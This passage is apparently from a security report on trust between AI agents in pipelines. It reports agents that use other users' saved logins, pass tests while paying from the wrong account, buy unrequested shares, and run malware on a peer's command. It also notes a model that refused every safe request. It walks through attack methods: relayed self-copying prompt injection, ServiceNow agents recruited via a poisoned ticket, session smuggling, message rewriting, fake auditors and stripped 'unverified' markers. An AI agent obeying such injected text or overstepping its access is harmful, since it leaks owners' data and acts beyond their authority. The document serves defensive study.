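| One memory store | Other agents' notes, including saved logins | Notes that other agents will read later | Nothing directly, but another agent may act on a note | It identifies who wrote a note, not whether the note is right |
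| One machine, through its local network address | Whatever a local service returns | Whatever that service lets callers change | Tasks, settings and approvals | Yes, if local callers have to complete it too |

### One process

Agent software often isolates agents less than it appears to. Zou and colleagues examined the code and documentation of several systems that run agents, as they stood in May 2026. One of them, AIOS, calls its central component a kernel and gives agents official calls for reaching models, memory and tools. But agents that run inside its server share one Python address space, so they can skip those calls and use the internals directly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions against a company's policies, but its core runs in the agent's own process, where other code can change the policies or avoid the check. Microsoft acknowledges this, describing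 the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

The researchers also scored each system in the comparison, but their scores favour their own design, which they haven't yet tested for speed or under attack. Their descriptions of where the code runs are more useful, because anyone can check them against the source.

Agents can share a process without sharing everything in it. OpenFang, another of the systems, can run agents' modules as WebAssembly, a format for code that can reach only the memory and functions its host provides. OpenFang's checks are mandatory for the agents it hosts, and a child agent can't have more permissions than its parent. These restrictions create a boundary inside one process, but it doesn't extend to an outside agent that connects over A2A and keeps its tools and memory elsewhere.

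### One user account

Operating systems mostly protect users from one another, so two programs under the same account can normally read each other's files and settings, and on some systems each other's memory. Anthropic's *Local access*, a guide for administrators of its Claude desktop software, states that in a folder attached with read and write access, the agent can read and write every file that the user's account can reach. The guide therefore advises against listing the home folder, which holds login keys for other machines and the files that run when a command window opens.

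Anthropic's software also had a flaw of this type. Its Cowork feature runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that provides one of the strongest boundaries available on a desktop. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574*, versions up to 1.2278.0 checked that the file containing the virtual machine existed and had the right version label, but not whether it had been altered. A program running under the user's macOS account, with no special privileges, could change the file, and the software would trust the altered machine every time it started.

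An attacker who can do this is already running code as the user and can probably read most of the user's files, so the extra damage may be modest. The attacker mainly gains code that survives a restart and runs inside something people regard as safe. A virtual machine protects the computer from the code inside it, but the image it starts from must also be out of reach of other agents on the computer.

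### One container or pod

A container gives its programs their own view of the file system, and two agents in the same container share that view. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, groups them into pods. Containers in a pod share a network address and usually a service login, but their files are separate unless someone gives them a common folder. It is therefore worth giving each container its own key, provided that the keys aren't stored in the common folder.

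*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four personal assistants and finds that isolating a group of agents as a whole does little to protect the agents in it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, with access to files, messages and accounts. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small alternative. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted file and network access.

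The researchers installed each system on a virtual machine and reset it to the same state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack had reached its goal, so they didn't have to rely on what the agent reported. They ran 16 attacks, through either an ordinary chat message or a malicious skill (an add-on with instructions and sometimes code), and gave each up to three tries. All four agents used the same open model, Qwen3.5. Grouping the results by what the attack had to get past brings out the pattern:

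| Attacks that worked, out of those that applied | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between users, skills and memory inside the agent | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| On the agent's own code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All attacks, including those on tools, network and logs | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's code, settings and secrets, but none of the five attacks between parties inside the container. One skill could read a secret that another skill had written to a file. A script in a skill could overwrite the agent's memory. In all four systems tested, one user could get a secret that another user had told the agent, and could make the agent message a stranger.

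Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, although only one of the two prioritizes security. More of the attacks applied to Nanobot, so it arguably did slightly better. But the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default, so a typical Nanobot installation would do worse.

These tests put several users and skills in one agent, but it seems safe to infer that the results also apply to several agents in one runtime. A skill can read its neighbour's file because both have the same access, and two agents in the same container would have the same access too.

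The choice of model matters more than Pirch and colleagues suggest. When they gave OpenClaw the stronger GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked. With IronClaw, the number fell only from 7 to 6. The researchers didn't rework their OpenClaw attacks for the new model because of the cost, but a real attacker would. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 fetched another user's secret and then blacked out part of it in the reply, so the system had let it read the secret. The better results therefore come from the model declining requests. Newer models may decline more of them, but this is still much weaker protection than preventing the agent from opening the file.

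### One memory store

Agents often save notes for later, and a company may keep all its agents' notes in one store so that they can learn from each other. A malicious agent could plant a false note there, which is worse than a false message because it may affect another agent weeks later. Shared memory can also do harm when every agent is honest.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent finds somebody else's password in its notes. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and filled a shared store with all 763 distinct logins from those users' histories. For each task, the store returned the five notes that seemed most relevant. These included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only giving each user a separate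 store brought it to zero.

The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek's model acted in someone else's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. A company that estimated misuse only by counting exposed passwords would badly overestimate it.

The results changed when the researchers removed the user's own login for one app and substituted another user's valid login, worded as if it were the user's own. Seven models each used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80–94%) and changed the other person's account in up to 15 of them. This stress test doesn't estimate how often the problem happens, but it isn't strange for a shared store to lack the right record and contain a plausible wrong one. In one run, the agent bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed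 all nine of the task's official tests, because they didn't check whose account had paid.

Misuse of logins fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1 when the same notes named the owner of each login ("Earlier session for" the person). Adding a rule to the agent's instructions to use a login only if it belonged to the requester was much less effective. Claude Sonnet 5 still used the wrong login in 25 of 35 runs with the rule, compared with 31 without it and 1 when the notes named the owners.

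The names in the notes help only if they are correct. When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner of the other user's login, DeepSeek's model used the login in 32 of 35 runs in one format and Claude Sonnet 5 in 30 of 35, about as often as with no name at all. An attacker who can write to the store can enter a false name. Authentication helps because the store itself can record the writer's identity from the login session. So and colleagues recommend this in addition to separate storage for each user.

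A handshake with the app would not reveal any of this, because the password is valid and the app cannot detect that the agent is working for someone else.

### One machine, reached through its local address

Programs on the same computer often communicate through a local network address called localhost. Other machines can't normally connect to it, so developers tend to treat anything that arrives there as coming from the owner.

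Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* describes how OpenClaw's gateway trusted local traffic. The gateway listened on localhost, handled logins, stored settings and controlled connected devices. But a web browser is also a local program, and it runs code from every page its user visits. Although browsers normally restrict what a page's script can do with other sites, they didn't block scripts from opening a WebSocket, a two-way connection, to localhost.

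On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reported that any website could silently take full control of a developer's agent. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a malicious page could guess the gateway's password by brute force. The attack worked without the victim installing anything or the agent reading a malicious prompt. OpenClaw released a fix on the day of the report.

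A local address shows only that the connection started somewhere on the machine, which could have been the buyer agent, a browser tab or a downloaded program. A local socket, which connects programs on one computer through the file system instead of the network, provides better evidence because the operating system can report which account and process is calling. SPIRE's helper relies on these reports. They are only as precise as the separation between accounts and processes, but they exclude web pages, which can't open such a socket.

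Mutual TLS would also have kept the malicious page out, because a page's script can't read a private key from a file. It wouldn't keep out another program that runs under the owner's account and can read the file. On a local connection, a handshake therefore helps most when the two ends run under different accounts or in different containers.

### Asking a neighbour with more access

Even if the company moves the mail agent into its own container, with its own key and no access to contracts, the mail agent can still ask the buyer agent for a contract.

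This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988 after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and the request did not indicate which one it should use.

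The buyer agent is in the same position as the compiler. An attacker sends an email that gets the mail agent to ask the buyer agent for a copy of the current draft, perhaps on the pretext of archiving it. The buyer agent requests the draft from the contract store, which checks that the buyer agent is allowed to read it. The buyer agent then passes the draft to the mail agent, which sends it to the attacker. The attacker never needs the buyer agent's key, and no access check fails.

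With separate keys, a handshake would tell the buyer agent's code that the request really came from the mail agent. That helps only if the code then uses the name. It could, for example, limit each request to what both agents may do:

$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{mail}} \cap P_{\text{buyer}}.$$

The mail agent isn't allowed to read contracts, so the buyer agent isn't allowed to read them while working for the mail agent. Rashidi's (2026) survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes SEAgent, a system that handles privilege escalation between agents this way and tracks how information moves between agents and tools.

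Hardy's compiler handled one user's request at a time, but the buyer agent's context may contain both an employee's instructions and the mail agent's message. If the model then outputs a request for the contract, ordinary code can't determine which text prompted it. The safe choice is to apply the tighter limit as soon as the mail agent's message enters the context. The buyer agent then can't use a supplier's email and the draft contract in the same task, although the employee sometimes wants it to.

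### The case for trusting your own agents

Companies have good reasons to leave their own agents unchecked. The mail agent and the buyer agent have the same owner, the same programmers may have written both, and neither was built to attack the other. Each extra account, key and container is also more to maintain. Signing messages inside a single process adds almost no security. If the mail agent can run code there, it can sign as the buyer agent. If it can't, the program that delivers the messages already knows which agent sent each one and can attach the name without cryptography.

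That last argument is correct, and a company that added signatures between agents in one process would be wasting its time. But the argument doesn't show that the agents should share a process, or that the buyer agent should do whatever the mail agent asks.

A company that owns all the agents in a runtime has some evidence of what their programmers intended. It has much less evidence of what a mail agent will do after reading an email from an outside attacker. A shared codebase may even increase the risk, since an email that manipulates one agent could well manipulate the next.

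A boundary between two agents is more useful the more they differ in who can influence them and what they can access. If two agents read the same documents and have the same permissions, an attacker who takes over one gains little by moving to the other, and a boundary would mostly be an inconvenience. The mail agent and the buyer agent differ greatly in both respects. Anyone can write to the mail agent, and the buyer agent can open confidential contracts and sign in the company's name.

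### What isolation costs, and where to put it

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs each app in isolation and lets apps interact only through defined interfaces that require permission. This fairly thorough separation added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the queries tested. The overhead was higher for the other queries and rose as a task used more tools.

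That overhead is noticeable, and a company might not want to accept it for every pair of agents. But running the mail agent under its own account or in its own container doesn't in itself require extra model calls, so it should add much less overhead. The software firm nilenso put an extra barrier around a tool that clones code repositories, and its *Sandboxing Megasthenes* (2026) reports that sending every tool call through an isolated worker adds some delay, though little compared with waiting for the model.

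nilenso considered small virtual machines and decided that they were too much work to operate. It chose a container with gVisor, a layer that handles most of a program's requests to the operating system itself, so that few of them reach the real one. Ordinary containers on a machine share the core of one operating system, and a flaw there can let a program out. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the software underneath many containers, that gave a specially made container access to the host's files. The survey also describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited deliberately planted container weaknesses. An agent that reads strangers' text and can run code should therefore have something stronger than an ordinary container.

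Blocking dangerous commands by name is a poor substitute for isolation. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 command blocklists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Researchers have almost never compared forms of isolation on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to say which is best.

The company could sensibly start by giving the mail agent its own account, container and key, and no access to the contract folder. The signing service and SPIRE's helper can then tell the two agents apart, so a handshake between them can establish which agent is on each end. The agents' notes go in separate stores, or at least in sections that the store keeps separate. Jing and colleagues expect such divisions of memory and privilege to hold up better than filtering prompts. The calendar agent and the meeting-notes agent can probably keep sharing a process,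 since they read the same invitations and can do little with them.

The two agents still need to communicate so that the buyer agent knows when a supplier has replied. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) found new attacks on IsolateGPT in which a malicious app interfered with how the central model planned and carried out a task, despite the isolation. The company should therefore limit what the agents can send each other. The mail agent's code could send a message number and the supplier's name in fixed fields, with no free text, and the buyer agent would decide from its own task list whether it had a reason to look at the message.

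## How do attackers exploit trust between agents in a pipeline?

Suppose the company gives the mail agent and the buyer agent separate containers and keys, and the two authenticate each other before every message. The mail agent still writes its summaries in prose, because fixed fields would leave out too much of what suppliers write. An attacker now can't reach the buyer agent's key, but can still get text into the buyer agent's context by emailing the mail agent.

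### What a trust assumption looks like in a prompt

Developers give agents prompts such as "You are the coding agent. Follow the planner's instructions." This divides the work sensibly, but it also gives the planner's authority to any text in the plan, including a sentence the planner copied from a web page. In other prompts, the trust is implicit. For example, a program inserts "Summary from the mail agent:" and then the summary, without telling the model how far to rely on it.

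Gojsalic and Dumančić (2025), in *The AI Agents That Trust Too Much*, tested an open-source system called LangManus. Its coordinator screens requests, its planner writes a plan, its supervisor assigns the steps, and specialist agents carry them out. The coordinator blocked a plain request to read a sensitive file and send it out, but let a similar task through when the testers disguised it as a diagnostic check and attached it to a request for a report on Gothic cathedrals. The planner listed the check as an ordinary step, and the supervisor assigned it to the coding agent, which found the testers' script in the shared conversation history and ran it. The user received a report on cathedrals that showed no sign of the attack.

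Gojsalic and Dumančić work for SPLX, which sells security testing, and most of the agents ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, so the test is weak evidence of how often current systems fail. The attack got through because only the coordinator screened the request for hostile content, and the later agents treated it as coming from a trusted agent.

A model also can't verify who sent a message. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) points out that A2A puts the sender's identity in a header of the web request, not in the message itself. Ordinary code can check that header, but the model sees only a text label that the developer adds, and a hostile peer can write a similar label inside its own message.

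Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models identify who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, then trained a simple classifier to recognize the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

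In a conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the text was marked correctly. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% with everything marked as the user's text, so the style of the text outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

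Labels still have some effect. Han found that a strong warning about messages from other agents reduced the share of attacks the model failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. The benefit shrank overall when the attacker added a line that made the message seem to come from the local user, though this varied between agent programs.

### One email, followed to the end

The supplier wants to see the law firm's comments on the draft. Someone at the supplier emails the company, falsely claiming that the company's purchasing team has agreed to send the current draft, with the lawyers' comments, before Thursday's call, and that the supplier's agent is ready to receive it. The email contains no hidden text and no order to ignore previous instructions, so a filter looking for these would find nothing.

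The mail agent writes in its summary, "Purchasing has agreed to send the supplier the current draft with comments before Thursday." The buyer agent treats this as an unfinished task and sends the supplier the draft with comments.

| Step | What software checks | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the mail agent | It came from the supplier's domain | Whether purchasing agreed to anything |
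| The mail agent summarizes it | The mail agent may read this inbox | Whether the summary separates the supplier's claims from known facts |
| The summary reaches the buyer agent | The mail agent sent it, and nobody altered it | Whether the mail agent had good grounds for it |
| The buyer agent opens the draft | The buyer agent may read this contract | Whether an employee wants it sent |
| The draft goes to the supplier's agent | Both certificates are valid, and the name matches the company's records | Whether this supplier may see this document |

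All the checks return the correct result. The last connection uses mutual authentication, but it sends the contract securely to the one company that shouldn't have it. This is a failure of authorization rather than authentication, and a rule in code about which documents each partner may receive would have stopped it.

*PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry evidence for their claims, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. In this case, "the sender is the very party whose claims are in doubt". Once one agent accepts a false claim, every later agent in the pipeline can use it as a premise.

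### Relayed injection

An attacker can write text that makes each agent in a pipeline pass on the attacker's instructions. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Prompt Infection*. Their injected text contained instructions to drop the original task, carry out new tasks suited to each agent's tools, and copy the whole text into the agent's output. It also included a space for collecting data. In the data theft version, an agent that reads documents picked up the text, a database agent added private records to it, and a coding agent sent the records to the attacker.

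The tests used chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks without an instruction to copy themselves rarely got past two agents. Self-copying attacks could go further, but they succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents saw the full history.

GPT-4o was not clearly safer than the weaker GPT-3.5. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injected text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but garbled the copy or made some other error. But once the models started following the injected text, GPT-4o carried out the attack more reliably.

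Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The injected text infected all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. The number of infected agents could at most double each round, so infecting 50 required at least six rounds. The text spread this well only when it also manipulated the score that determined which memories an agent recalled; otherwise, the infection died out.

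Mutual authentication would not have stopped these attacks, because the attacker's text enters through a document and every later message comes from the agent named as its sender.

A result in Paul and Nandy's *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) seems to contradict this. In their system of six agents for analysing financial documents, signing each message and recording its origin cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They explain that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but an agent that has read a poisoned document doesn't need to forge one, because its own software signs whatever it writes. The improvement therefore probably comes from blocking messages that skipped the normal signing step, or from the record of origin. Signing made no difference to injections through documents and other tool outputs, which still succeeded 43% of the time,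 and the supplier's email would arrive that way.

### Recruiting a more powerful agent

An attacker who reaches a weak agent may be able to make it call a stronger one. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share tasks. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni had used this feature to access protected records.

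Costello set up two standard agents that only an administrator could use. One summarized and categorized tickets, and the other could read and change records. Costello then logged in as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and wrote a ticket with instructions for any agent that read it to copy the contents of a protected ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

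When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, the platform brought in the second agent, which read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. In other tests, the same approach gave an attacker's account the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack relied on default settings. Agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, where they could discover each other. They also ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, which makes this a confused deputy problem. ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval, so customers can prevent it by requiring approval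 for powerful tools.

Mutual authentication between the two agents would not have helped, because both were genuine, an administrator had started the task, and the platform had put the agents in touch. The important identity was the ticket author's, which a handshake between the agents doesn't reveal. Under the rule of thumb David C cites, reading the ticket would have reduced the agents' privileges to those of its author, who couldn't open the protected ticket.

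### A peer that keeps asking questions

A hostile agent can adapt its messages to its target's replies, whereas the wording of a poisoned email is fixed once it arrives. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, calls one form of this attack "agent session smuggling". A client agent sends a normal request over A2A, and the hostile remote agent sends extra questions or instructions before returning the expected result. The user usually sees only that result.

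In Unit 42's two demonstrations, a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio asked a research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. Over 17 log entries between the original request and the final answer, the financial assistant gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user had not asked for.

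Follow-up questions are a normal part of delegated work. The buyer agent should tell the reviewer agent which country's law applies to the contract but not what other suppliers charge, yet both questions arrive in the same session from the same verified agent. Unit 42 attributes this to implicit trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and two demonstrations don't show how often it would work.

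Authentication helps here if the research assistant is an impostor. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards for this reason, but notes that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. A handshake also wouldn't stop an agent that was hostile from the start and had a valid certificate in its own name, though it would give investigators a reliable record of which agent to blame.

### Rewriting messages in transit

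*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which all of the system's own agents are honest. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one agent and passes them to a separate language model. That model writes new instructions for the victim and adjusts its next attempt based on how the conversation develops. The attacker knows the task but not how the other agents are connected or which models they use.

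He and colleagues tried this on groups of GPT-4o agents that they connected in several ways. These are the success rates with the AutoGen kit:

| How the agents were connected | Changing answers to biology questions | Adding code that scans the user's file names | Making the system refuse biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| In a tree, with two levels | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
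| Everyone to everyone | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| At random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

Discussion partly protected the biology answers, since an honest agent could object to an obviously strange one. It did little against the extra code, which didn't interfere with the program the user wanted. The protection for biology answers also depended on when the targeted agent spoke. When every agent was connected to every other, the attack's success rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3% if the attacker targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second.

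The results also varied between two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases whichever agent received the altered messages. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or chief product officer agents, which He and colleagues attribute to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase. Attacks through the chief technology officer and programmer agents, which take part in writing the code, succeeded 45% to 69% of the time.

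Mutual authentication with encryption would stop this attack when the agents communicate over a network, unless the attacker controls a gateway that decrypts the traffic. It wouldn't help when all the agents run in one process, as they often do in systems built with these kits.

### How doubt disappears

The supplier claimed that purchasing had agreed, and the mail agent repeated this as its own statement. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) calls this verification-status laundering and measures its effect on models that approve or refuse other agents' actions.

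Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with proper authorization and risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Each request came with a note, and only the note changed. In one version, the note had the marker "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed the claim of authorization to a planner agent. In another, it just stated that the action was authorized. These are the approval rates for some of the 11 models:

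| Model | No claim of authorization | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved everything that came with a claim, marked or not, so it could not become less cautious. Many of the models are small or old, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer, showed the largest change.

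Nobody has to remove the marker on purpose. Hu checked what ordinary summaries and shortened memory notes did to it. Summarizers dropped the doubt completely in 10% to 13% of cases. Models that compressed notes for storage did so in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Suppose a claim passes through three such compressions, and each one independently loses the doubt 36% of the time. The chance that the doubt survives is

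$$(1 - 0.36)^3 \approx 0.26.$$

If a later agent sees only the shortened note, it can't restore what an earlier one left out.

Hu also ran a whole pipeline with a summarizer, a memory compressor and a separate model to approve the action. The approving models accepted between 0% and 5% of the risky requests with the marker intact, but between 57% and 81% after the pipeline. However, one of the three approving models also refused every safe request when the marker was in place.

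When Hu used a better summarizer, the wording about verification survived in 98% of cases, but two of the approving models still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the authorization first and mentioned the missing verification at the end, so the connection between them was easy to miss.

Authentication doesn't address this problem. One of Hu's smaller tests suggests that naming the source of a claim also does little to warn an agent. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky requests when the note said the claim was unverified, and 87% when it said only that the requester had reported it. Adding "according to the supplier" to the mail agent's summary might not make the buyer agent much more careful.

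### A test with more than 100 agents

In most of these experiments, researchers set up a handful of agents for a single task. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes. Agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and pay each other. The platform limited their use of tools, made them wait 30 minutes between posts, and restricted agents with poor reputations.

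In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message, disguised as a relay game, with instructions to fetch and send back its owner's private wallet data, then forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls at the owners' expense. No agent recognized the attack and ended it, and the message stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

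Another attack hid where a request came from. The researchers told one agent, Charlie, that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent, Bob, and should report on Bob's setup. Charlie wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages Bob disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact. Charlie passed these on to the attacker. Bob had no way of knowing that anyone other than Charlie was involved.

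The researchers also manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented further evidence against the accused agent.

In a different test, three fake auditors contacted an agent within eight seconds, and each named the other two as people who could confirm the audit. The agent sent them summaries of its private conversations. Another agent added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one remarked that several people making the same claim is not a credential.

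Mutual authentication would have changed little in these attacks, because the hostile accounts were properly registered and the other agents were genuine. More detailed credentials could have helped in two cases. If each agent's credential had named its operator, the target could have seen that the same person ran all three auditors. With a signed record of the original requester, like the token Lotfi and colleagues propose for A2A, Bob could have seen who was behind Charlie's questions. Code would have to attach that record, because Charlie's model wrote a new message that didn't mention the attacker.

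Microsoft Research doesn't give success rates for most of these attacks, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Microsoft later contrasted them with an earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, and said that even GPT-5 struggled in the network. The contrast suggests that the network made agents more vulnerable, but the models differed as well as the settings, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

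Some agents became harder to fool. A few started posting security warnings without specific instructions, and one wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. But they had picked up this advice from a peer's post, and an attacker could spread bad advice on the forum in the same way.

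## Do language models trust other agents more than they trust people?

The buyer agent was acting on a summary from the mail agent when it sent the draft contract to the supplier. People often explain failures like this by claiming that language models trust other AI agents more than they trust people, so a model will do things for an agent that it would refuse to do for a person. If that is right, attackers should go through an agent whenever they can, and each agent a company adds to a pipeline makes the next one easier to fool.

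The best-known evidence that language models trust other agents more than people is an experiment on models from 2025. It shows that those models were very easy to attack, but it is much weaker evidence that they favoured other agents.

### The malware experiment

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 language models would install malware on the computer running their agent. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3. The agents could run commands in a terminal, and an attack succeeded if the malware ran and gave the researchers remote control of an isolated test machine.

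The malicious command could reach the agent by three routes:

- **Direct.** The user's own request contained the command.
- **Document.** The researchers hid the command in tiny white text in a document. An innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved the document to answer it.
- **Peer.** One agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

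The researchers tried six prompts on each route, combining two hostile messages with three ways of writing the command, and ran each prompt up to three times. One message replaced some letters with digits and demanded immediate action. The other told the model to disregard what it knew and run the command before answering anything. The researchers counted a model as vulnerable to a route if a single attempt succeeded.

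By that rule, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to the direct route, 15 to the document route and all 18 to the peer route. One of the six prompts worked on every model through the peer route, so that result doesn't depend on combining different prompts. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat their peers as inherently trustworthy, and will run a command for another agent that they resist when it comes from a user or a document.

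Only three models could support that last conclusion, because the other 15 ran the malware on every route. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document route, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct route. All three ran the malware when a peer agent passed on the command.

### Why two sets of figures circulate

People still quote percentages from an earlier version of the paper, which were very different. The last column below adds to the headline figures by counting every combination of model and prompt in the current version's detailed results.

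| Route | Earlier version, 17 models | Current version, 18 models | Successful combinations, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | 80 (74%) |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 63 (58%) |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | 88 (81%) |

The choice of models explains little of the change, since 16 of them appear in both versions. The main difference seems to be the number of attempts. The earlier version describes only one of the two hostile messages, while the current one gives each model six prompts and counts a success on any of them.

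More attempts push all the figures towards 100% and squeeze the differences between them. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time by one route and 50% by another. After six independent tries, the chances of at least one success are

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.5^6 \approx 0.98.$$

The gap between the direct and peer routes fell from 41 percentage points in the earlier version of the paper to 6 in the current one, and a 6-point gap is only one model out of 18. In the earlier version, documents were more dangerous than users, and Lupinacci and colleagues described trust as rising from users to documents to peers. In the current version, documents are the least dangerous of the three.

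Comparing the 108 combinations is fairer than using the one-success rule, and the attack still worked slightly more often through the peer than directly. It worked only through the peer in 22 combinations and only directly in 14. If the route made no difference and these 36 cases were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. The cases aren't really independent, since each model appears several times, so the evidence that the route matters is even weaker.

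The wording of the attack also mattered a great deal. With the message that swapped letters for digits, the peer route worked in 49 of 54 combinations and the direct route in 33. With the other message, the peer route worked in 39 and the direct route in 47. If models had a general preference for other agents, the peer route should have worked more often with both messages.

The earlier results also had exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the malware when a user asked it to and when it found the command in a document, but not when another agent asked.

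### Trust in a peer, or obedience to a caller?

The tests differed in more than the sender, although Lupinacci and colleagues say they kept the agents' structure the same so that only trust between agents could explain the results.

On the direct route, the model read the command together with one of the hostile messages. On the peer route, the first agent read the hostile message and the second usually received only the command. The second agent therefore had less reason to be suspicious, regardless of who sent the command.

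The two agents also had different jobs. The agent on the direct route was a technical assistant that handled users' requests. The second agent's only task was to carry out what its caller asked and return the output. Its standing instructions were "You are invoked by other agents to complete specific operations", followed by a request to work efficiently and securely.

The experiment therefore compared

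$$P(\text{run} \mid \text{peer, bare command, executor})$$

with

$$P(\text{run} \mid \text{user, hostile message, assistant}).$$

To measure trust in peers, the wording $w$ and the role $r$ have to stay the same while only the sender changes:

$$P(\text{run} \mid \text{peer}, w, r) - P(\text{run} \mid \text{user}, w, r).$$

The researchers could have tested this by giving the second agent the same bare command from a user, with instructions that described users as its callers. If the malware ran just as often, that would mean the agent obeys whoever fills the caller's role. Without that test, the results fit either explanation.

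Some of the direct attacks also suggest that "trust" is the wrong word. In 11 of the 80 combinations that worked, the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

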